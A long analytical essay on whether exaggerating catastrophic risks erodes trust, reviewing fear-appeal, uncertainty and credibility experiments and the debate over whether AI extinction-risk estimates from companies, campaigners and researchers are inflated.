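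Most of these experiments varied something other than exaggeration, though people sometimes cite them as proof that exaggeration backfires. They varied how frightening a message was, whether it was overconfident, whether it contained an exposed error, or whether a scientist openly advocated a policy. "A seven-foot rise in the sea would flood this city" is frightening and may be accurate. "The sea will rise four feet" is less frightening, but it is overconfident if the evidence supports anything from one foot to seven. The IPCC's date for the Himalayan glaciers was an exposed error, because the audience learned that it was wrong. A scientist can openly advocate a policy, such as closing coal plants, without misstating any facts.

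An honest speaker and a strategic exaggerator might both use frightening content, sound overconfident, be shown to be wrong or advocate openly. Experiments on these behaviors therefore don't show how audiences react to dishonesty.

### Frightening content

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer of the University of California, Berkeley, produced the much-cited evidence that alarming messages can backfire. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) they proposed that many people need to believe the world is just, orderly and stable. News of a catastrophe that will strike blameless children threatens this belief, and people may protect it by doubting the catastrophe.

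Their first experiment involved 97 Berkeley students. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, the researchers first measured the students' politics, their scepticism about global warming and how strongly they believed in a just world. The students then read dire messages with or without proposed solutions. Firm believers in a just world became less sceptical after reading the version with solutions and more sceptical after reading the one without. The other students didn't show this pattern.

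Kaplan's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, with 45 people recruited online. Half of them unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the other half gloomier ones such as "Often, justice will not prevail". Everyone then watched two videos made by the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning charity, one showing a train speeding towards a small girl and the other showing anxious children imitating a ticking clock. Afterwards, the people who had unscrambled sentences about a just world were 29% more sceptical about climate change than the others, and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprints.

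Everyone in the second experiment watched the same videos, so it compares two states of mind rather than two messages. The messages in the first experiment differed in whether they offered hope, not in how likely they made disaster sound.

The second experiment was also very small. With about 22 people in each group, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread). Researchers usually take a difference seriously only if it is about twice that size. If the true effect were 0.3 standard deviations, which is respectable for a short message, researchers with 45 participants would detect it only about one time in six. When they did, they would report an effect roughly twice its true size or larger.

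Feinberg and Willer came to share this concern. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), Willer, Abeles and colleagues called the original studies underpowered and proposed repeating them with 6,860 people.

Both men also worked on a much broader test, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). In five replications with 3,216 people, the team found limited evidence that three highly cited messaging strategies were persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the strategies changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. Compared with effects of that size, a 29% difference among 45 people looks much too large, though the just-world theory may still be right.

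### Shares, trees and policies

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested a frightening message against a neutral one on a far larger scale, with 59,440 participants from 63 countries. Each participant read either one of 11 climate messages or a passage from a literary text. One message, in a "doom and gloom" style, was designed to make people feel bad about the consequences of climate change.

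The effect of the gloomy message depended on what the researchers measured:

- It increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, the largest gain from any of the 11 messages. Even sceptics became more willing.
- It appeared to reduce the number of trees people earned by doing a tedious number-searching task, in which each completed page paid for one real tree.
- It lowered support for climate policies among people who started with low to moderate belief in climate change.

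Doom messages were shared more, but support for policy fell among the people advocates most needed to persuade, so an advocate who judged the messages by shares would wrongly conclude that they work. Keith Gaby of the Environmental Defense Fund told Kaplan that strong messages are useful for "activating people who are already with you". The sharing result fits his view, but the result for trees doesn't.

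The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to get through, so people may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, and five of the other messages increased planting. The researchers also raise the possibility that a vivid account of the danger makes planting a tree seem futile.

The average participant scored 85.7 out of 100 for belief in climate change, so the drop in policy support involved a minority. The organisers had ruled out deception, so in Risbey's terms they were testing an alarming message rather than an alarmist one. They didn't ask whether anyone trusted scientists less after reading it.

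### Fear appeals about health

Researchers have studied health warnings for much longer, and their results mostly suggest the opposite. A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people by stressing the harm they will suffer if they don't follow its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with a total of 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals improved a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

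Feinberg and Willer claim that a dire message without a solution makes some people more sceptical. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested a similar idea and found that fear appeals worked better when they assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would help. Messages without either assurance were less effective but not harmful, which conflicts with Feinberg and Willer's claim.

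The conflict may be partly due to the difference in subject. Someone frightened by a message about tetanus can get vaccinated, and fear appeals worked better for one-time actions like that than for habits such as exercise. A person can't take any one-time action that will protect them from a melting ice sheet or an AI that escapes human control. So the average effect of 0.29 probably overstates the effect of frightening people about those dangers.

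Critics doubt the pooled average even for health messages. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which opponents argue that fear makes people defensive and that fear appeals rarely work. Some experiments backfired. *Misinformation lingers in memory* recounts a study by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, increased belief in the false link between vaccines and autism. The average may also be too high, because only 9% of the articles were unpublished and researchers are less likely to publish experiments in which fear appeals fail.

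It is easier to show that alarming messages frighten people than that they change behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) covers 54 articles and finds that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in it, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

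In the pooled data, fear appeals worked better when they stressed the audience's own risk and the severity of the harm. An advocate can stress personal risk without inflating the probability. In a 1984 study, Siero and colleagues compared two messages about breast cancer that both said one woman in fourteen would develop it. The stronger one added "You also run that risk!" and stressed how many women die of the disease. It changed behaviour by 0.24 standard deviations, measured more than two weeks later among 269 women, which is most of the effect of a typical fear appeal.

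### Who gives the warning

A few of the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected also varied how credible the speaker seemed. In 1975 Fukada gave fear appeals to four groups of women. Each effect in the table is in standard deviations and comes from a sample of 76:

| Message | Less credible source | More credible source |
|---|---|---|
| No assurance that the advice works | −0.19 | 0.58 |
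| Assurance included | 0.31 | 0.89 |

A more credible source added 0.77 without the assurance and 0.58 with it. The assurance added 0.50 when the source was less credible and 0.31 when it was more credible. For these women, who gave the warning mattered more than whether it offered a remedy. A 2012 study with 134 people in each condition found a smaller advantage for a credible source (0.25 against 0.06), and a 2008 study with only 30 in each found a slight disadvantage.

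If Fukada's pattern is typical, an advocate who loses her credibility may lose most of her ability to frighten people, even when the next danger is real. But the women read about a speaker who was either credible or not from the start, and people may react more strongly to someone they used to trust.

How much the audience already knows may matter too. In 1974 Smart and Fejer tested frightening messages about marijuana and about a fictional drug. The marijuana messages had a slightly negative effect on intentions (−0.05 among 856 non-users and −0.17 among 249 users), but the effect for the fictional drug was 1.66, among 194 people. The simplest explanation is that people had their own ideas about marijuana, while everything they knew about the fictional drug came from the warning. Another possibility is that non-users were already determined to avoid marijuana, which would leave little room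 for improvement. Most people know about advanced AI or ice-sheet collapse only from what others tell them, so they are closer to the people warned about the fictional drug.

### Admitting uncertainty

Schneider feared that expressing doubts would keep a scientist off television, and many advocates fear that it would also weaken the warning. One reason to think it would is what psychologists call the "confidence heuristic", people's tendency to find confident speakers more persuasive.

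Lauren Howe and four colleagues tested how stating the uncertainty in a prediction affects trust in scientists, using a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. One group read only that scientists expected the sea to rise by about four feet over the next hundred years. A second group also read a worst case of seven feet, and a third read both of these and a best case of one foot (Stanford University, *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm credibility*, 2019). The share reporting high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher in the third group than in the first.

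Half the participants then also read that storm surge could make the effects of the rising sea worse "in unpredictable ways". This statement wiped out the gain, leaving high trust 4.9 points lower among people who read it than among those who had seen only the single estimate. Both results held regardless of education or party. They are not very precise, since if the three groups were the same size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about three points between any two of them.

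In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe also reports that people who read the full range thought sea-level rise was a more serious problem, although an advocate might have expected the words "as little as one foot" to reassure them. Howe's version of the prediction, with both ends of the range, is 26 words long, so it would have fitted into Schneider's twenty-second television spot.

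The storm-surge result is more awkward for honest scientists, because some uncertainty can't be expressed as a range. Climate scientists don't know all the ways warming will affect storms, and AI researchers know much less about what a system more capable than humans would do. A scientist who says so may lose some trust for being accurate. Hinton took that risk when he told the BBC that nobody really knows how to estimate p(doom). But readers of the storm-surge sentence were also told that things could be worse, so they may have been reacting partly to the additional bad news.

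Other experiments on uncertainty have had mixed results. *Preregistration* (2026), a plan for a large experiment on trust in climate scientists, reviews them and concludes that admitting uncertainty seems to increase trust on average, but the effect depends heavily on context. It lists van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, among the studies that found some negative effects. In studies with positive effects, people put more trust in a fictional climate scientist who acknowledged the limits of her knowledge, and rated scientists who presented both sides of an argument as more expert.

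### Confidence that turns out to be misplaced

Howe's readers never found out how far the sea rose. Other researchers have let the audience learn whether a confident speaker was right.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two experiments in which people chose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. Credibility depended on calibration, meaning whether a witness was confident about the things she got right and hesitant about the things she got wrong. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. If both witnesses misremember the colour of a car, the one who swore to it should lose more credibility than the one who said she wasn't sure.

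This resembles what Bayes' rule recommends, since a quiet year counts far more against a 90% warning than against a 10% one.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, found the same pattern with advisers. Accurate advisers gained from displaying confidence, while confident but inaccurate ones ended up with low credibility. But when information about the advisers' accuracy was unavailable or costly to get, people trusted confident advisers.

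That exception covers most warnings of catastrophe. Voters can't check anyone's record of predicting human extinction, and checking even a climate scientist's record takes more effort than most people will make. If these results carry over, an overconfident advocate gains influence now and loses credibility only if a deadline passes while people are still following the issue. This strengthens the case for also forecasting smaller disasters, as Tetlock's project does.

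Exposure doesn't always hurt an overconfident speaker. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore reported in 2013 that people who acted confident through their posture and tone of voice kept their higher status after others learned that they had overrated their abilities. It may be harder to hold speakers to account for a confident manner than for a specific claim, such as a witness's statement about the colour of a car. This would help few people who warn of catastrophe, since their claims usually reach the public as quotations.

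During the COVID-19 pandemic, official projections changed within weeks, and researchers could study how such changes affected trust. Kreps and Kriner (2020) ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty in a projection could increase support for science-based policy in the short term, but if the projection was later reversed, that gain could shrink and trust in science could fall. Stressing the uncertainty from the start could also erode trust in some contexts, though the possible loss was smaller than the one after a reversal.

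They also found that criticism of the science from Democratic politicians damaged trust more than criticism from Republicans. Listeners who discount for motive should respond this way. Americans in 2020 expected Republicans to criticise the experts, so they learned little when Republicans did. They learned more from a Democrat's criticism because they expected Democrats to side with the experts.

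### Scientists who take sides

Curry argued that scientists face Schneider's bind only if they try to influence policy. Experimenters have asked whether scientists lose credibility just by trying, even when they don't exaggerate.

John Kotcher and colleagues, in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), showed 1,235 Americans one of six versions of a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. The versions ranged from a plain report of a finding to calls for specific policies. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and not when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from existing power plants. Trust in climate scientists in general was about the same after all six posts.

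This suggests that audiences object to particular policies more than to advocacy itself, though the evidence comes from only one post by a stranger. But a 2020 experiment by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland, cited in *Preregistration*, found that people trusted climate scientists less after reading a message about the need to change individual behaviour or public policy to address climate change.

Endorsing a politician is riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Floyd Zhang (2023) told some of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and gave others different information about the journal. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and were less likely to request its articles on vaccines when offered them. They also trusted scientists in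 general less. Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly, if at all, and the endorsement hardly changed anybody's opinion of the candidates.

Zhang's experiment shows that trust can fall sharply along party lines without any false or inflated claim about a danger. Trump supporters took the endorsement as an elite cue about which side the journal was on. Anyone who blames exaggeration for a partisan loss of trust, as Ebell did, has to rule out this kind of effect first.

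### Warnings about AI

Similar research on AI began only recently, and it concerns frightening content rather than exposed error. Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing social biases. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about either AI as an existential threat, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

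The extinction headlines raised people's average rating of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Throughout, people remained more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

The strongest evidence that extinction warnings distract people from present harms came from the second experiment, in which people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance. In the first, extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms.

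Worrying about extinction therefore doesn't seem to make readers worry less about AI's other risks. That doesn't fully answer the critics, who also complain that extinction takes up newspaper space and politicians' time. Both are limited, whereas a participant can rate every risk highly on a ten-point scale. An online experiment can't measure how much space or time extinction takes up. Hoes and Gilardi also studied only the immediate effect of a few headlines, while real readers see such stories for years.

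A longer and more personal warning had a larger effect on some people at a Harvard University event in March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, took questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports what the audience thought.

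Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the shift, because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median could move only from one range's midpoint to another's. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents didn't change their answer.

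The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have changed their views the most because they had the most to learn, or because they were the least able to spot a weak argument. The results are consistent with both explanations, and the drop among the experts comes from only two people. After about an hour, newcomers' confidence in their own estimates had also risen more than anyone else's.

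The survey is weak evidence about the public, since people who attend a talk with that title are unusual. Even before the talk, their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in 2023, though part of that gap may come from the assumption about unimpeded companies. Kestin and Soares had no control group, and they acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after hearing the speaker. Still, only six of the 89 lowered their estimates, which suggests that a very alarming message needn't drive away a willing audience.

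Neither study measured whether people trusted the person giving the warning. Polls about the extinction warnings of September 2026 reached more ordinary audiences, but pollsters can't control what people have heard.

### When the audience learns that the speaker knew

In the experiments on witnesses, advisers and pandemic projections, people learned that a speaker had been wrong, but not that the speaker had privately believed something else. Advocates who exaggerate strategically state a higher probability than they believe, and none of these experiments tested what happens when an audience discovers that an advocate has done this.

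The closest experiment to this kind of exaggeration is an economics study, *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020). A leader privately learns about the likely return on a joint investment and advises followers whether to invest. The investment is often better for the leader than for the followers, so the leader is tempted to recommend it too often. To remain credible, leaders sometimes held back from recommending investments that might have paid them. Sobel's theory predicts this patience when an adviser expects to need people's trust again. But the followers were playing a game about money, in which everyone could expect some self-interest. People may judge a scientist or a campaigner by a stricter standard, and may feel more betrayed.

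A direct test would be simple to design. Everyone would read an advocate's warning that some disaster has a 20% chance of happening, and the researchers would then divide them into three groups:

- The first would learn that the evidence supports only 5%, and that the advocate sincerely believed 20%.
- The second would learn that the evidence supports only 5%, and would also read a private message in which the advocate gave 5%.
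- The third would read the same private message, but learn that the evidence supports 20% after all.

The first two groups would have the same information about the danger, so any difference in trust between them would be due to the dishonesty. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether people forgive an exaggerator who turns out to be right.

The researchers should also ask how far people trust other advocates who give the same warning. In the earlier example, if a scandal convinced listeners that half of all advocates exaggerate, rather than one in ten, an honest warning of a 20% risk would raise their estimate only to 14%, instead of about 18%. Honest advocates' loss of credibility could matter more than that of the advocate who was caught, but its size depends on how far people generalise from one liar to a whole field.

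A fourth group, who never read the warning, would show whether people over-correct when they learn that a warning was worthless. If the second group ended up rating the danger lower than the fourth, the exaggeration would have backfired in the strict sense, by making people less worried than no warning at all.

The researchers would have to invent the advocate's private message, because the critics of Schneider, Sagan and the East Anglia scientists never produced a real one.

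## The charge that AI risk estimates are inflated, 2023 to mid-2026

Critics of AI warnings don't seem to have found such a private message either. They also mean different things by exaggeration. Some accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to sell products or to win rules that hurt their competitors. Some accuse campaigners of inflating the numbers to get attention and action. Others accept that the people who are worried are sincere but think they have talked one another into high estimates. Others argue that nobody has a sound basis for any number.

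Critics often run these charges together, but only the ones against companies and campaigners allege strategic exaggeration.

### Companies that warn about their own products

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said that some large firms would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). Open-source developers let anyone download and change their models. If governments required a licence for every large model, a rich company could afford the paperwork, but a developer who gives a model away might not. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, his Halloween letter in The Batch that year, Ng said that some companies' lobbyists were already asking for a licensing requirement.

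The investor Marc Andreessen borrowed a distinction from the history of Prohibition in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that his venture capital firm, a16z, published in June 2023. Baptists wanted a ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was harmful, and bootleggers wanted one because they could profit from illegal sales. In the argument over AI, as SiliconANGLE (2023) explained, the "Baptists" spread the panic and the "bootleggers" take advantage of it. Bootleggers who warn of extinction without expecting it are exaggerating strategically, unlike Baptists who believe their own warnings. Andreessen then blurred the distinction by saying he would question the Baptists' motives too.

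In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve an industry, or one company in it, instead of the public. Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had shared an essay in which he wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sacks had named a possible motive, but that isn't evidence that Clark wasn't afraid.

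Fear of AI might also help to sell it. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch in October 2024, Ng wrote that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to excite investors, since anything that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". In April 2026, Fortune called fear "pretty effective marketing" after Anthropic said its new Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public. But Fortune added that the fear might be justified in this case, and a warning that helps sell a product can still be accurate.

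Andreessen, Sacks and Ng, who make this charge, could lose money if governments restricted AI. Andreessen and Sacks are venture capitalists, and Ng runs a fund that invests in AI companies. Having an interest in the outcome doesn't make either them or the people they accuse insincere.

One way to test the marketing charge is to look at who gives the warnings. In 2024 Elon Musk was the only head of a Big Tech company who said explicitly that AI might end humanity. Most of the others, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, dismissed the idea. If talk of extinction reliably sold software, more of them would probably have tried it. But this is weak evidence about smaller companies such as Anthropic, which had less to sell besides AI.

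The estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* include 10–25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 10–30% from Musk. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers put the risk of extinction within 100 years at 14.4% on average. Amodei's and Musk's estimates are close to that average, though well above the typical researcher's. That makes it hard to call their figures wildly inflated by the standards of their field. It doesn't prove that they are sincere, because someone who wanted to frighten the public without looking foolish might choose a similar number.

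Thomas Edison's campaign against alternating current in the 1880s and 1890s is a useful precedent. Edison had invested in direct current, and he arranged public electrocutions of animals to show how dangerous his rival's system was. He frightened people about a competitor's product, whereas AI companies warn about a technology they also sell. Ng thinks a company can still gain by telling customers, "Unlike the dangerous AI products of my competitors, mine will be safe!" Edison seems to have believed his own warning, though, since he refused to invest in alternating current even when his colleagues advised him to.

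### Campaigners and their messages

In his 2023 letter, Ng also accused people outside the companies, writing that individuals could gain attention and speaking fees by spreading fear, and that nonprofit organisations could raise money "to combat the phantoms that they've conjured". He said he didn't doubt that many of the worried people were sincere.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a persistent critic of AI safety campaigns, has made this charge in more detail. In *2024*, published by Techdirt, she describes hundreds of organisations funded with $1.6 billion from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She also objects to how some of them test their messages. According to a summary of her argument in the newsletter Ben's Bites, campaign groups ran surveys to find which descriptions of AI best convinced people that it would cause extinction. "Dangerous AI" worked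 better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

Message testing shows that a group wants to persuade people, but not that it believes less than it says. A campaigner who expects extinction can choose different adjectives for different audiences without changing the probability they give. But a group that told Republicans the risk was 50% and Democrats that it was 10% couldn't believe both figures.

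Weiss-Blatt's complaint about statistics is stronger. In *The AI Dilemma*, a lecture whose presenters included the technology critic Tristan Harris, the audience heard three times that half of more than 700 surveyed researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or of losing control of AI. Weiss-Blatt went through the survey's anonymised answers and called this claim false in the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*.

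AI Impacts' larger survey of 2,778 researchers, in 2023, asked about extinction in several ways. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. "Half of researchers" is therefore fair for the top of that range but overstates the bottom. An advocate who quotes only the top figure is selecting evidence, which can mislead people as badly as a false number. But an advocate who privately believes the risk is 90% could also do this without ever stating a probability higher than his own.

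### How sincere people could end up too high

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest several ways AI risk estimates could become inflated. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then they work among others who think the same. It is reasonable for people who believe a technology is that powerful to worry that it will change the world for the worse. Narayanan and Kapoor think the AI safety community is even more of an echo chamber, where a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause.

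Someone who thinks the probability of catastrophe is 40% but says 80% to impress colleagues is misreporting their belief. This is strategic exaggeration only if they also want to move people to act. They are also hard to tell apart from someone whose colleagues have persuaded them that the probability is 80%.

Selection alone can make advocates' estimates look inflated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 researchers honestly believe the risk is 5% and the other 100 honestly believe it is 80%. One in a hundred of the calmer researchers campaigns about it, and one in four of the frightened ones does. That gives 9 campaigners who say 5% and 25 who say 80%:

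All researchers: (900 × 5% + 100 × 80%) / 1,000 = 12.5%

Campaigners: (9 × 5% + 25 × 80%) / 34 ≈ 60%

The public would hear an average almost five times higher than the field's, even though nobody has exaggerated. The real list of public estimates looks a bit like this, with more than 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, and more than 80% from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety.

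Estimates can also creep upwards. Ng says he has seen people start with mild statements about AI, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist. After a few steps, they may feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said. The head of an American group that campaigns for a pause in AI development has described something similar in herself. In 2023 she put the chance of the worst outcomes at 20–40%. Later it felt more like 60%, partly because of real events but mainly because she had felt scared and powerless every day. She said this openly and called the creep harmful, which a strategic exaggerator would not be expected to do.

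Ng also admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess. Explaining beliefs by their social causes is problematic because it applies equally well to everyone, since a sceptic of AI risk at a company where everybody is excited about AI also has colleagues to please.

### Numbers without a sound basis

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

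A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting past cases, as insurers do with the accidents of similar drivers. But AI has never caused an extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that proposed comparisons, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about losing control of a superintelligent machine.

A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. This works fairly well for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often a large one should occur. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

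That leaves judgement, which a forecaster might defend by pointing to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record can't reveal whether someone overestimates very rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster, and another who is equally good but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The forecasters therefore differ on only about 1% of events, and on those their average scores differ by roughly 0.01 under a common scoring rule. Over all events the gap is about:

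0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Luck makes individual scores vary far more than that, with a variance of about 0.1. The uncertainty in an average over N events is √(0.1 / N), which shrinks to 0.0001 only when N reaches 10 million. It takes around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling the forecasters apart.

Their conclusion that the overestimation is "simply empirically undetectable" is too strong, because the huge number comes from testing people mostly on ordinary events. Suppose instead that the cautious forecaster gives 1% to each of 1,000 independent events whose true probability is 0.1%. She should expect about ten to happen, but typically only about one will. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing no more than one would be about 1 in 2,000. So a test made up only of rare events would quickly reveal her overestimation. The more serious objection is that such a test still wouldn't show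 that her skill carries over to an event unlike any before it.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, critics can't confidently call the estimates inflated either, because they would need some basis for a lower number. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, writing that even the lower forecasts "may be vast overestimates, and we just can't know for sure". But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. A reader asked how they could be confident of that, given how uncertain they think everything else is. They don't answer this in the essay, though they promise a later one on the subject.

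### What surveys and forecasters say about private belief

The median of 5% in the AI Impacts survey shows that many researchers, not only company executives and campaigners, see a substantial chance of disaster. The survey gives less support to advocates who say 90%, since most researchers give far lower estimates.

Severin Field surveyed 111 experts for the 2025 paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* but didn't ask them for a probability. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone who thinks the risk is 2%, for example, can want researchers to take it seriously and still think that advocates who say 50% are overstating it.

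Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the others, the 77% would correspond to a smaller share of everyone he contacted:

(77 / 2) / (77 / 2 + 23) ≈ 63%

That would still be a majority. But the bias could be larger, or it could run the other way if sceptics were keener to register their objections. Field also had each participant read one of four passages, ranging from an ordinary news article to a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. None of the passages clearly changed participants' views, which suggests that a frightening passage doesn't easily move experts.

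The Forecasting Research Institute has compared specialists with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes its 2022 tournament, in which both groups spent months estimating risks and trying to persuade each other. The organisers paid participants for being persuasive, but few changed their minds. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI.

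| Group | Question | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried experts, later project | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, later project | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |

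The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' in the tournament, and the worried experts' estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics' in the later project. Researchers found that many of these disagreements came from basic differences in worldview, not only in views about AI. The worried experts are unlikely to have all been deliberately exaggerating for months in front of opponents who had good reason to question them.

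The tournament is imperfect evidence of private belief, though. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored soon enough to pay the winners, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Someone who privately believed the risk was 10% but expected others to say 3% had a reason to answer 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that published medians from one tournament could also become the obvious answer in the next.

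The gap also can't show which side is right. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more, because past research found that superforecasters do better than specialists. But the superforecasters seem to have been too cautious about AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to advances in AI that later happened, while the specialists gave 24.6%. A fair comparison would also include advances that didn't happen, since anyone who gives everything a high probability will look good on the ones that did. Someone can also be right that AI will improve quickly but wrong that it will kill everyone.

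*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the latest round of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, in which the institute asked panelists about smaller harms as well as a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. As in Tetlock's project, people should eventually be able to check the forecasts of smaller harms against what happens.

### Resignations and open letters

People's sacrifices can be better evidence of their beliefs than their survey answers. When Ng accused large companies of creating fear, Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google "so that I could speak freely about the existential threat". By July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In an article about Jacob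 Coxon and Evan Hubinger's warnings that September, Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023.

Suppose that half of the people who warn of extinction are sincere. One in ten of the sincere ones resigns over it, but only one in a hundred of the exaggerators does. (These numbers are invented.) The probability that somebody who resigned is sincere is then:

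(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 91%

The probability that somebody who stayed is sincere is about 48%. So a resignation is strong evidence of sincerity, but staying is only weak evidence against it, because most sincere people stay too. Critics sometimes ask how anyone who believes in a 10% chance of extinction could keep building AI. Those who do may think that less careful people would otherwise build it.

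Such acts are stronger evidence when the person gives up more. Hinton was 75 and already famous, so he probably gave up less by leaving Google than a young engineer with a mortgage would have. Someone who signs a letter alongside their company's founders gives up even less. A resignation also shows only that someone thinks the danger is serious, not whether they put it at 5% or 50%. If someone who quit over a 5% risk later announced 50%, the resignation would make the inflated figure more convincing.

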